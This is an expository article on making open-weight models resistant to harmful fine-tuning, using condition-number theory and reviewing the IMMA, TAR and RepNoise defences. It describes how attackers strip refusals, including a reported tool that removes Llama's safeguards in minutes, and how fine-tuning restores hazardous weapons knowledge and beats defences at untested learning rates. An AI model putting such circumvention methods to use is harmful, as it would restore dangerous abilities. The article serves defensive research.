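# Condition numbers of fine-tuning losses and making harmful fine-tuning harder

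## Why the shape of the loss decides how fast a model can be fine-tuned

Model immunisation means changing a machine-learning model before release so that harmful retraining is slow or fails, while the model still works for legitimate purposes. Zheng and Yeh proposed it in 2024 for models that generate images from text. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) connected it to the condition number, a quantity from numerical analysis that compares the curvature of a training problem in its most and least curved directions. When the two curvatures differ widely, the standard training method makes slow progress. On this account, immunisation means making them differ widely for harmful training but not for legitimate training.

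A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of an already trained model. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work. An attacker can use it to give a model a harmful ability or to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

### What the attacker controls

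An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI ran on its own systems, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs do not help much either, since whoever runs the model can switch them off, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights.

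The attacker can choose almost everything about the fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) lists the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns error into weight changes), the schedule of step sizes and the number of updates. The defender acts only once, before release. The attacker's one constraint is that the resulting model must comply with harmful requests and still be capable, because a model that writes harmful text but has lost its fluency is of little use.

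Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work harder. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty by the number of training steps that harmful fine-tuning needs. The defender changes the model once before release, trying to maximise that number while preserving the model's original performance. The paper excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on the old one's outputs). Such attackers don't need to fine-tune the released weights.

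Fine-tuning as a service gives an attacker much less access. A customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it and controls how that training is done. In the version that *Surgery* (2026) describes, the tuned model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer sends it requests over a network through an API. The attacker is a customer who mixes harmful examples in with harmless ones. According to *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), such a customer controls the proportion and content of the harmful examples and doesn't need to know the model's architecture or parameters.

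*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the literature most often assumes an attacker who has access to the data but not the weights. A defence built for that attacker may rely on steps the provider takes during the customer's training. For example, *Antibody* (2026) has two stages: the first prepares the model, and the second makes some examples count more than others during fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues count only the first stage as a defence for open weights, because an attacker can skip the second.

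A model can also be altered without fine-tuning. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report of 2026, describes how reporters used a free tool called Heretic to remove the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts the number of models altered by the same technique on the sharing site Hugging Face at over 6,000. Such tools edit the weights directly, and Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* quotes a description of Heretic as working "without expensive post-training". A defence that only slows fine-tuning therefore does not stop them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning and model editing separately among many possible kinds of tampering, and adds that current off-the-shelf safeguards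 typically fail across that range.

### Training as descent

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. For a language model, it is the average error in predicting the desired text. An attacker's examples pair harmful requests with answers that fulfil them, so a falling loss means the model is learning to comply.

Think of every possible setting of the weights as a point on a map and of the loss as the height of the ground there. The gradient, written ∇ℒ, is the list of slopes at the current point, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest climb. Gradient descent steps the other way, again and again:

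wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℒ(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes for a given slope. Practitioners mostly use variants of this rule, such as stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. The theorems are simplest for the plain version, and the theory of immunisation starts with it.

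An attacker also has to choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory and which Zloczower and colleagues use for their own test attacks. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B are trained. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, d is 12,288. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 pair holds about 98,000. LoRA cut the memory required to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

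Linear probing trains fewer parameters than the other methods. It treats a network as a feature extractor, which turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called features, followed by a final layer, which takes weighted sums of those features to produce an answer. The attacker keeps the extractor fixed and fits a new final layer for the harmful task. Zheng and colleagues analyse this case. With a squared-error loss, it is ordinary linear regression on the extractor's features, so the mathematics of the next few paragraphs applies exactly. It is a less realistic case for language models, because an attacker who has the weights can train the other layers too.

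### Curvature, the Hessian and κ

How far a step can safely go depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes along the way. The slope at a single point doesn't show this. With one weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With n weights, there is a second derivative for every pair of them, and the Hessian is the n-by-n matrix that holds them all. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody writes it out. For a linear probe with a thousand features and one output, it is a thousand by a thousand, which a laptop can handle.

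A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Those of a Hessian are the amounts of curvature along a set of mutually perpendicular directions, without regard to sign. Write σmax for the largest and σmin for the smallest. The condition number is

κ = σmax / σmin

where Zheng and colleagues in effect take the smallest singular value that is not zero. (Along a direction of exactly zero curvature, a squared-error loss does not change at all, so there is nothing to learn.) A loss with κ = 1 looks like a round bowl. At κ = 10,000 it looks like a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost level floor.

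A loss is L-smooth, with smoothness constant L, if its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that the curvature of such a loss is at most L in size everywhere, and that gradient descent with any learning rate below 2/L lowers the loss at every step until the gradient reaches zero. Above that rate, this decrease is no longer guaranteed and training may diverge. The usual choice in theory is 1/L.

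κ and L are easy to confuse. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 raises L a hundredfold but leaves κ unchanged, and an attacker who divides the learning rate by 100 gets the same sequence of weights as before. If only the steepest curvature increases a hundredfold, L and κ both rise. The attacker must still cut the learning rate, but the smaller steps now slow progress in every other direction.

The feature extractor affects κ through the Hessian. For a linear probe with squared error, Zheng and colleagues write the Hessian as θᵀKθ, where θ is the matrix of a linear feature extractor and K = XᵀX summarises how the inputs X vary together. (A constant factor of 2 cancels in κ.) The formula depends on the inputs and the extractor but not on the task's labels. If the extractor produces two uncorrelated features of equal size, the curvatures along them are equal and κ is 1. Shrinking one feature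 tenfold reduces the curvature along it a hundredfold, which raises κ to 100. The new final layer can still make exactly the same predictions by putting a weight ten times larger on the shrunken feature, but gradient descent needs far longer to find that weight.

### From curvature to a number of steps

A loss with just two weights, a and b, makes the mechanism visible:

ℒ(a, b) = ½ (100a² + b²)

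Its curvatures are 100 and 1, so κ = 100, and its lowest point is at a = b = 0. Suppose training starts at a = b = 1 with a learning rate of 1/100. The slope in a is 100, so the first step takes a to 0. The slope in b is 1, so the same step moves b only to 0.99. Each later step removes another 1% of what remains of b, so b takes 69 steps to halve. A larger learning rate would shrink b faster, but the high curvature in a limits how large it can be. At 0.021, each step multiplies a by −1.1, so a overshoots 0 by more each time and training diverges.

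The general theorem concerns strongly convex losses, those whose curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction at every point. Such a loss has a single lowest point, w⋆. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) defines the condition number of such a problem as κ = L/μ, and for the squared loss of a linear probe, whose Hessian is the same everywhere, that is the ratio σmax/σmin again (provided no singular value is zero). With a learning rate of 1/σmax, gradient descent satisfies

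‖wₜ − w⋆‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w⋆‖²

After t steps, the squared distance to the optimum is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. The proof follows the two-weight example. One step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature σ by 1 − ησ. With η = 1/σmax, this factor is 0 for the steepest direction, 1 − 1/κ for the flattest, and in between for the others, so the total error shrinks at least as fast as the error along the flattest direction.

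The bound reaches 1% of its starting value when (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ = 0.01. For large κ, this happens at t ≈ 4.6κ.

| κ | Factor per step | Steps until the bound reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | about 46,000 |

A defender who could raise the κ of a harmful task from 100 to 10,000 would thus multiply this figure by a hundred. A fine-tuning run that used to take an hour would then take about four days.

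### How far the bound can be trusted

The inequality gives an upper bound on the number of training steps, but a defender wants a lower bound. The upper bound is also loose. In the argument above, the distance itself shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ at each step, so the squared distance shrinks by the square of that factor. This halves the step counts in the table, to about 230 at κ = 100 and about 23,000 at κ = 10,000. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that a better learning rate, 2/(σmin + σmax), replaces κ by (κ + 1)/4 in the count, which reduces the table's 46,000 steps at κ = 10,000 to roughly 11,500. The count remains proportional to κ after either change. But a large κ may not slow harmful learning at all if what the attacker needs to change lies along the steep directions.

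A more serious gap is that real networks are not strongly convex. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) explains why this is true of networks with more weights than their training data can determine. The best settings of such a network form continuous curves and surfaces instead of isolated points. The loss is constant along these surfaces, so some curvatures are zero, and because the surfaces bend, the loss is not convex even close to a solution. LoRA adds non-convexity of its own. Its weight change is a product, BA, so a loss that is convex in the full matrix is generally not convex in A and B. B also starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero on the first step. A condition number computed for a linear probe therefore doesn't guarantee how fast an attacker can fine-tune the model with LoRA.

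Part of the theory holds without convexity. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires only that the squared length of the gradient be at least 2μ times the excess loss, which is the loss minus its minimum. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* proves that, under this condition, each step of gradient descent multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L, the same form as before. *Loss landscapes and optimization* argues that sufficiently wide networks satisfy a local version of the condition over most of the space of weights. So the ratio L/μ is still meaningful for deep networks, though μ is no longer simply the smallest curvature. It now measures how small the gradient can get relative to the excess loss, and it is close to zero if the landscape has a plateau, where the loss is high and the gradient tiny.

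Rosati and colleagues drop κ and use L alone, so their results cover smooth losses of any shape. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the point training moves toward. For plain gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no longer than ε is (L·D)²/ε². For convex losses they use Nesterov's accelerated method, the best possible of its kind, which brings the loss within ε of its minimum in about √(2L·D²/ε) steps. A hundredfold increase in L multiplies the first count by 10,000 but the second by only 10. An attacker picks the optimiser after seeing the weights, so it is safer to plan for the tenfold increase.

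### What a defender could change

Rosati and colleagues use these formulas to identify what a defender might try to change before release: the distance D to a harmful optimum, the presence of places where training gets stuck, and the curvature.

They see little promise in slowing harmful fine-tuning by moving the model further from good settings for the harmful task. Fine-tuning is quick because a pre-trained model already lies close to good settings for many tasks, including harmful ones. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from those settings by training it to do worse on harmful data, but they report that it has proved ineffective. In the strongly convex case, distance matters little. Doubling it adds about 1.4κ steps (139 at κ = 100) regardless of the run's length, while doubling κ doubles the total number of steps. L and the distance D affect the number of steps equally only in their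 bound for general smooth losses.

Sticking points are local minima with a high loss, where gradient descent gets stuck. According to Rosati and colleagues, they are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the updates. Several defences nevertheless try other ways to make harmful training stall or ruin the model.

The remaining factor is curvature, which a defender can change a great deal without changing what the model can do. In the two-feature example, shrinking one feature raised κ from 1 to 100, but the probe could still make every prediction it could make before. An attacker has the same freedom, and one who notices the shrunken feature can multiply it by ten before fitting the probe, which returns κ to 1.

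## Early defences: simulating the attacker, and adding noise to harmful features

The earliest defences for open-weight models tried to make harmful fine-tuning harder without targeting the curvature of the loss. IMMA, for image generators, and TAR, for language models, simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during the defender's training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack works poorly. RepNoise instead scrambles the features that a language model computes from harmful text, so that an attacker has fewer useful features to start from.

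### IMMA: searching for a bad starting point

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained to predict the random noise added to a picture, with the help of a caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. Researchers had already found ways to erase a concept from such a model, for instance by training it to ignore an artist's name, but *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024) showed that erasure gives a released model little protection. After erasure, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of the model's pictures, averaged over ten kinds of object. Three passes of LoRA fine-tuning over 20 pictures raised this to 45.5%.

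Their remedy is a two-level (or bi-level) optimisation, which places one optimisation problem inside another:

max over θ of ℒ(x₁; θ, φ⋆), where φ⋆ = arg min over φ of ℒ(x₂; θ, φ)

Here θ are the weights the defender will release, and φ are the weights the attacker trains. The attacker may train new weights, such as LoRA's thin matrices, or some of the model's own. The batches x₁ and x₂ are drawn separately from pictures of the harmful concept. In the inner problem, the attacker starts from θ and looks for the φ with the lowest loss. In the outer problem, the defender looks for the θ from which even the attacker's best φ does badly. The idea comes from meta-learning, where researchers usually want the opposite, a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

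Solving the inner problem fully for every change to θ would take far too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh alternate between one gradient step on φ and one step on θ in the direction that raises the loss. To make up for the short inner loop, φ keeps its value from the previous round instead of being reset. If the attacker trains some of the model's own weights, the algorithm also copies their new values into θ before the defender's step. When they left out either detail, the attacker could still learn the concept. Dropping the inner loop and simply maximising the harmful loss damaged the model, which then produced poor pictures even after fine-tuning on an unrelated object.

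The defender's steps change only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. In the main test, the defender used 20 pictures of each erased object and the attacker used 20 others. After the LoRA attack, the classifier recognised the object in 2.2% of pictures from the immunised models, compared with 45.5% without immunisation. For parachutes, the figures were 0% and 91%. The attack partly restored churches, for which the figures were 11.8% and 73.4%.

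After immunisation, recognition of the nine objects that nobody had tried to erase fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% in the model immunised against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. Anyone releasing such a model would lose much of its legitimate use to block a single concept.

Other tests gave smaller effects. For eight artists' styles, immunisation reduced the similarity between the attacker's pictures and the originals by 15% to 40% on one automatic measure, DINO, but by only 1% to 9% on another, CLIP. All 30 people in a user study nevertheless judged the pictures from unprotected models closer to the originals. After the LoRA attack, an erased model produced 60% less nudity than the original Stable Diffusion and an immunised one produced 80% less, so immunisation roughly halved the amount the attacker recovered.

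The paper also tests whether immunisation can stop the model from learning a particular object, such as somebody's chair, from a handful of photographs. Against Textual Inversion, which trains only a new word for the object, immunisation cut DINO similarity by 37% on average. Against DreamBooth, which changes the network itself, it cut similarity by 12%, and for a chair and a lighthouse the attacker did better on the immunised model than on the original. In nearly all of these tests, the attacker used the same method as the inner loop. When one used DreamBooth and the other used Textual Inversion, the paper gives example pictures but no scores.

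### Several concepts at once

A real release would have to resist many harmful concepts. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, take one simulated step for each concept, which yields N slightly different models, θ′₁ to θ′ₙ. The outer problem needs a single model, so they merge them:

max over θ of Σᵢ ℒ(xᵢ; Merge(θ′₁, …, θ′ₙ))

Most weights in the merged model are plain averages, except for the matrices in the cross-attention layers that process the prompt. Each of these must reproduce every fine-tuned model's output on that model's own concept, and among the matrices that do so, the method picks the one that least changes the output on ordinary prompts. This least-squares problem has an exact formula for its solution, so the defender can compute how a small change in θ alters the merged model. The inner steps use the image generator's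 ordinary training loss, and the defender no longer has to choose a particular fine-tuning method to defend against.

On three sets of three erased objects, LoRA fine-tuning restored recognition to 39.0% without immunisation, 15.6% with IMMA trained on all three objects together, and 1.4% with the merging method. With merging, recognition of other objects fell only from 81.7% to 77.1%. This loss is much smaller than in the earlier paper, but the two papers used different erasure methods, so merging may not explain the whole difference. Both similarity tests stopped early, after 400 LoRA steps for erased concepts and 40 steps for personal objects, so they don't show how the model would fare against an attacker who trained for longer.

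### TAR: 64 simulated steps on a language model

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied two-level optimisation to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. The method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), is mainly meant to stop an attacker from restoring expert knowledge that could help in building biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The WMDP benchmark measures such knowledge indirectly with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

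TAR starts by suppressing the knowledge. A preliminary round of training pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward fixed random vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). This lowers accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage is meant to make the suppression last:

min over θ of λ₁ · E[ℒ_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · ℒ_retain(θ)

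In this formula, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, and E averages over a set of simulated attackers. The tamper-resistance loss ℒ_TR measures how far the attack has succeeded. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance resisting attacks against keeping the model useful. For each hazardous subject, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attackers, each of which trained all the weights for 64 steps at one of two learning rates. The defender made 750 updates in response.

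The second term, ℒ_retain, preserves the model's abilities. It combines the usual error in predicting harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the second stage. Penalizing this distance discourages changes to how the model processes harmless text.

IMMA's outer loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then came down again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. TAR trains the model so that entropy is still high after the attack. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy can reach at most ln 128,256 ≈ 11.8, which is also the attacker's loss when every token is equally likely. In one 1,000-step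 attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7.

When the model should keep refusing harmful requests, the outer loss is the one from direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. This loss is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful reply. Entropy would be the wrong target for this task because a refusal has to be readable.

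### The gradient that TAR leaves out

To improve θ, the defender needs to know how a small change in it would affect the loss after 64 steps of attack. For plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives the exact answer. A step takes θₖ to θₖ − η∇ℒ(θₖ), so a small change in θₖ carries over to the next point multiplied by I − ηHₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at θₖ. If g is the gradient of ℒ_TR at the end of an attack of K steps, its gradient at the start is

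(I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−1}) g

TAR replaces every bracket with the identity matrix and applies g directly to the original weights, which meta-learning researchers call a first-order approximation. This avoids the heavy computation of second derivatives, but the discarded brackets contain the curvature that the attacker will encounter. TAR can still change that curvature as a side effect of raising the loss at many points along the path, but its updates contain no direct information about which change would help. The multi-concept version of IMMA does differentiate through its inner step, which takes much less computation when there is only one step.

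Another shortcut reduces the number of simulations by using one 64-step attack to supply many shorter ones, such as its first 4 or 8 steps. Even so, training used eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

### How well TAR resisted

The biosecurity model then underwent 26 attacks, and each of the other models underwent 24. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and the attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and choice of weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. RMU is an earlier unlearning method, and the last column shows results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, without the hazardous subject.

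| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU but lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. Reducing λ₁ from 4 to 1 for biosecurity recovered most of the lost knowledge (62.5%) but raised accuracy after attacks to 39.9%. The model could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity accuracy rose only to 30.1%.

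When TAR does keep accuracy on hazardous knowledge low, the attacked model also does badly on general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but a legitimate user whose harmless dataset happens to include a little hazardous biology may also end up with a damaged model.

TAR modestly improved refusals after fine-tuning on harmful conversations. The TAR model gave a harmful answer in 63.9% of attempts to extract one, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was less safe than the ordinary model, at 31.4% against 14.7%. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

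A revised version of the paper corrects two problems with the original evidence. The harmless training data had accidentally included some hazardous material, and a bug had made the test attacks present examples in orders the simulated attacks had already used. After the corrections, the plateau lasted for 500 steps regardless of the order. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the result depended on the order, as an outside team had also found.

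### RepNoise: removing what the attacker would build on

Safety training usually leaves harmful knowledge in the model and teaches it to answer differently. Fine-tuning can then bring the old behaviour back quickly. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out to remove the knowledge from the features themselves, at every layer. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

ℒ = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

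The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, and α and β are constants. Each harmful answer is paired with a safe answer to the same question, and RepNoise applies the noise and ascent terms only to the tokens that differ, because otherwise the model would also lose its ability to understand the question.

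The argument for adding noise uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A network computes its output from its features Z alone, so the output can't contain more information about the input X than Z does. If Z is noise unrelated to X, no final layer can turn it into a harmful answer to a particular question. Rosati and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly adds a little new behaviour on top of existing features. If the useful features are gone, an attacker would have to rebuild them, which should take many more training steps.

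This mechanism does not depend on poor conditioning. If the harmful features were independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the Hessian of a squared-error linear probe would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and κ would be 1. Gradient descent would converge almost immediately, but to a useless solution. If an attacker keeps the extractor fixed, noise raises the lowest loss they can reach, whereas a high κ only slows convergence. An attacker who trains the whole model can try to repair the features.

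RepNoise's training procedure also doesn't guarantee the removal of information that the argument relies on. It compares a batch of activations, taken together, with a batch of random draws. The two can match even if each activation still identifies its input perfectly, just as a list of people's heights can follow a bell curve while each height belongs to a known person. Measurements suggest that RepNoise did remove some of the information. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations was worse at telling harmful from harmless text after RepNoise than before.

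The paper's theory explicitly leaves out curvature. It starts from a formula for the probability that training leads from one set of weights to another. The formula includes the divergence of the gradient, which for a loss is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, or the total curvature. Rosati and colleagues set this term to zero and leave the Hessian to future work.

### What the noise added

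The main experiments attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, an earlier Meta model, with question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. A classifier scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. All three models in the table scored 0.05 before the attack.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
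| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Without the noise term, the defence helped against the weakest attack but failed against the others. RepNoise's effectiveness also depended on which layers it trained. With the earliest layers frozen during RepNoise training, an attack with 1,000 examples brought the score to 0.73. Freezing the last third of the layers instead made almost no difference.

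The defended model kept its general abilities, scoring 0.45 on MMLU against the original's 0.46. It also learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. However, training on one of these tasks weakened the defence, and the attack that had scored 0.08 before this training scored 0.27 after it.

The main tests favoured the defender, who trained on the same examples the attacker later used. RepNoise also withstood attacks using kinds of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails, but attacks using a different set of harmful questions could break it. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can also defeat it. A low score doesn't always mean the model stayed safe. At learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, the attacked model scored 0.00 because its text was no longer fluent.

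### Attacks outside the simulation

A defence that simulates attacks in an inner loop may protect against those attacks but not against similar ones. Suppose the harmful loss depends on a single weight, ℒ(w) = ½hw², and the defender can choose the curvature h. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If the simulated attackers all use η = 0.1, setting h = 30 makes this factor −2, so every step quadruples the loss and the simulated attacks fail. But a real attacker who lowers η to 1/30 reaches the minimum in one step. With only one weight, the condition number κ is always 1, so there is no flatter direction to slow the attacker down.

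TAR's simulated attackers used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. None of the 26 test attacks used a higher rate, but Tamirisa and colleagues still found that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA and some learning rates not used in training. Later independent tests tried a wider range of attacks on both TAR and RepNoise, and the defences did worse.

Defenders can add an attack to the simulation once they know about it. Fine-tuning that combined harmless text with hazardous biology defeated an earlier version of TAR, restoring accuracy to 58.7%. After a 64-step version of this attack was included in training, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. But an attacker can look for new combinations after the model is released.

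TAR is also limited by the number of steps it simulates. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the longer loops produced higher and longer plateaus. Simulating 64 steps gave protection for 500 real ones, which is encouraging, but the objective covers only the simulated steps. A high loss at the end of the simulation might mean that every later step will make little progress, or only that the attacker started further from the minimum, which adds few steps if the loss is strongly convex.

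None of the three defences includes a test of whether immunisation is possible for a given pair of tasks. Rosati and colleagues state what an immunised model should achieve: harmful fine-tuning should take more steps than the attacker can run, even on unseen harmful examples, while the model keeps its abilities and remains trainable on harmless data. A defender can check a finished model against these requirements, but can't use them to determine in advance whether any set of weights could meet them. For example, IMMA lost 21 points of accuracy on other objects, and the two-level objective gives no way to tell whether a better optimiser could have avoided the loss or whether those objects depended on the same features as the erased one.

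## When a linear feature extractor can be immunised

For some pairs of tasks, no defender can slow harmful fine-tuning without slowing legitimate fine-tuning too. Zheng and colleagues study which pairs these are in the simplest case, where the feature extractor is linear and the attacker fits only a new final layer by least squares. They define an immunised model in terms of condition numbers and give a formula for the curvatures involved. The formula is wrong in general, but a short derivation that doesn't use it gives the limit on what a defender can achieve.

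### The attacker's regression problem

An input x is a list of D numbers, such as the pixel values of a small picture. The extractor is a D × D matrix θ, which turns x into D features, xᵀθ. Let the rows of a matrix X be the attacker's N inputs, and let y hold their labels. A linear probe with weights w predicts Xθw, and its loss is

ℒ(w) = ‖Xθw − y‖²

The gradient is 2θᵀXᵀ(Xθw − y). Differentiating again removes the labels and leaves the Hessian:

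∇²ℒ = 2θᵀXᵀXθ = 2θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

Zheng and colleagues drop the factor of 2 and call K the data covariance matrix, although a covariance matrix is usually computed by first subtracting the average input and dividing by N. For a unit vector u, uᵀKu is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along u. This sum, called the "spread" below, measures how strongly the data are present in that direction.

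The primary task has one such matrix, K_P, and the harmful task has another, K_H, but the defender chooses a single θ for both. The Hessians are therefore H_P = θᵀK_Pθ and H_H = θᵀK_Hθ, so almost any change to θ alters both.

### Three requirements

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if it meets three conditions:

(a) κ(H_H) is much larger than κ(K_H).

(b) κ(H_P) is no larger than κ(K_P).

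(c) A probe on the immunised features can reach a primary loss close to the lowest that any θ allows.

Setting θ to the identity matrix gives H_H = K_H, so K_H describes an attacker who ignores the extractor and fits the probe to the raw inputs. Condition (a) therefore requires the released features to be a much worse starting point than the raw inputs, but the definition sets no threshold for how much worse. In this linear setting, the attacker loses nothing by going back to the raw inputs. That option is much less attractive with a deep network, because raw pixels are usually poor features. For deep networks, Zheng and colleagues instead compare the immunised model with the original trained one.

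Condition (b) protects legitimate users only when they work on the primary task. It gives no assurance to someone who wants to fit a probe for a third task.

Any invertible θ satisfies (c) exactly, because for any probe with weights w on the raw inputs, the probe θ⁻¹w makes identical predictions from the features. The attacker can therefore also reach the same lowest harmful loss as before, so the definition concerns only how fast training converges.

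### A formula that fails when features interact

To see how θ shapes the curvature, Zheng and colleagues use the singular value decomposition θ = UΣVᵀ. The extractor measures the input along perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, multiplies each measurement by a stretching factor σ_θ,i, and rotates the result. Let γⱼ and qⱼ be the singular values and vectors of K. Their Proposition 3.2 gives the singular values of the Hessian as

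σᵢ = Σⱼ (σ_θ,i · (uᵢᵀqⱼ) · √γⱼ)²

Since K is the sum of the matrices γⱼqⱼqⱼᵀ, the right-hand side simplifies to σ_θ,i² · uᵢᵀKuᵢ, the squared stretch along uᵢ times the spread of the data along uᵢ. This is an appealing reading of the Hessian, but a two-feature example contradicts it. Take

θ = diag(2, 1) and K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. The directions u₁ and u₂ are the coordinate axes, and the spread along each is 2, so the formula gives 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 2 = 2. The actual Hessian is

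θᵀKθ = [[8, 2], [2, 2]]

Its singular values add up to 10 and multiply to 12, so they are 5 ± √13, or about 8.61 and 1.39. The condition number is about 6.17, but the formula gives 4.

The formula uses the diagonal entries 8 and 2 but leaves out the off-diagonal 2s, which measure how the two features vary together. The mistake is in Appendix B.1, where the proof writes the Hessian as V(MMᵀ)Vᵀ for a certain matrix M, divides each row of M by its length, and treats the result as orthonormal. This division makes the rows unit vectors but doesn't make them perpendicular. Rows i and k are perpendicular only if σ_θ,i · σ_θ,k · uᵢᵀKuₖ is zero. When that holds for every pair, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the proposition is correct. For an invertible θ, this means each uᵢ must be a singular vector of K.

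The diagonal entries of such a matrix always lie between its smallest and largest singular values, so the formula never overstates κ, but it can understate it by any factor. Suppose θ is the identity and K = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]], which describes two strongly correlated inputs. Any pair of perpendicular directions can then serve as the uᵢ. With the coordinate axes, the formula gives 1 and 1, so κ = 1, while with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) it gives the correct values, 1.99 and 0.01, so κ = 199.

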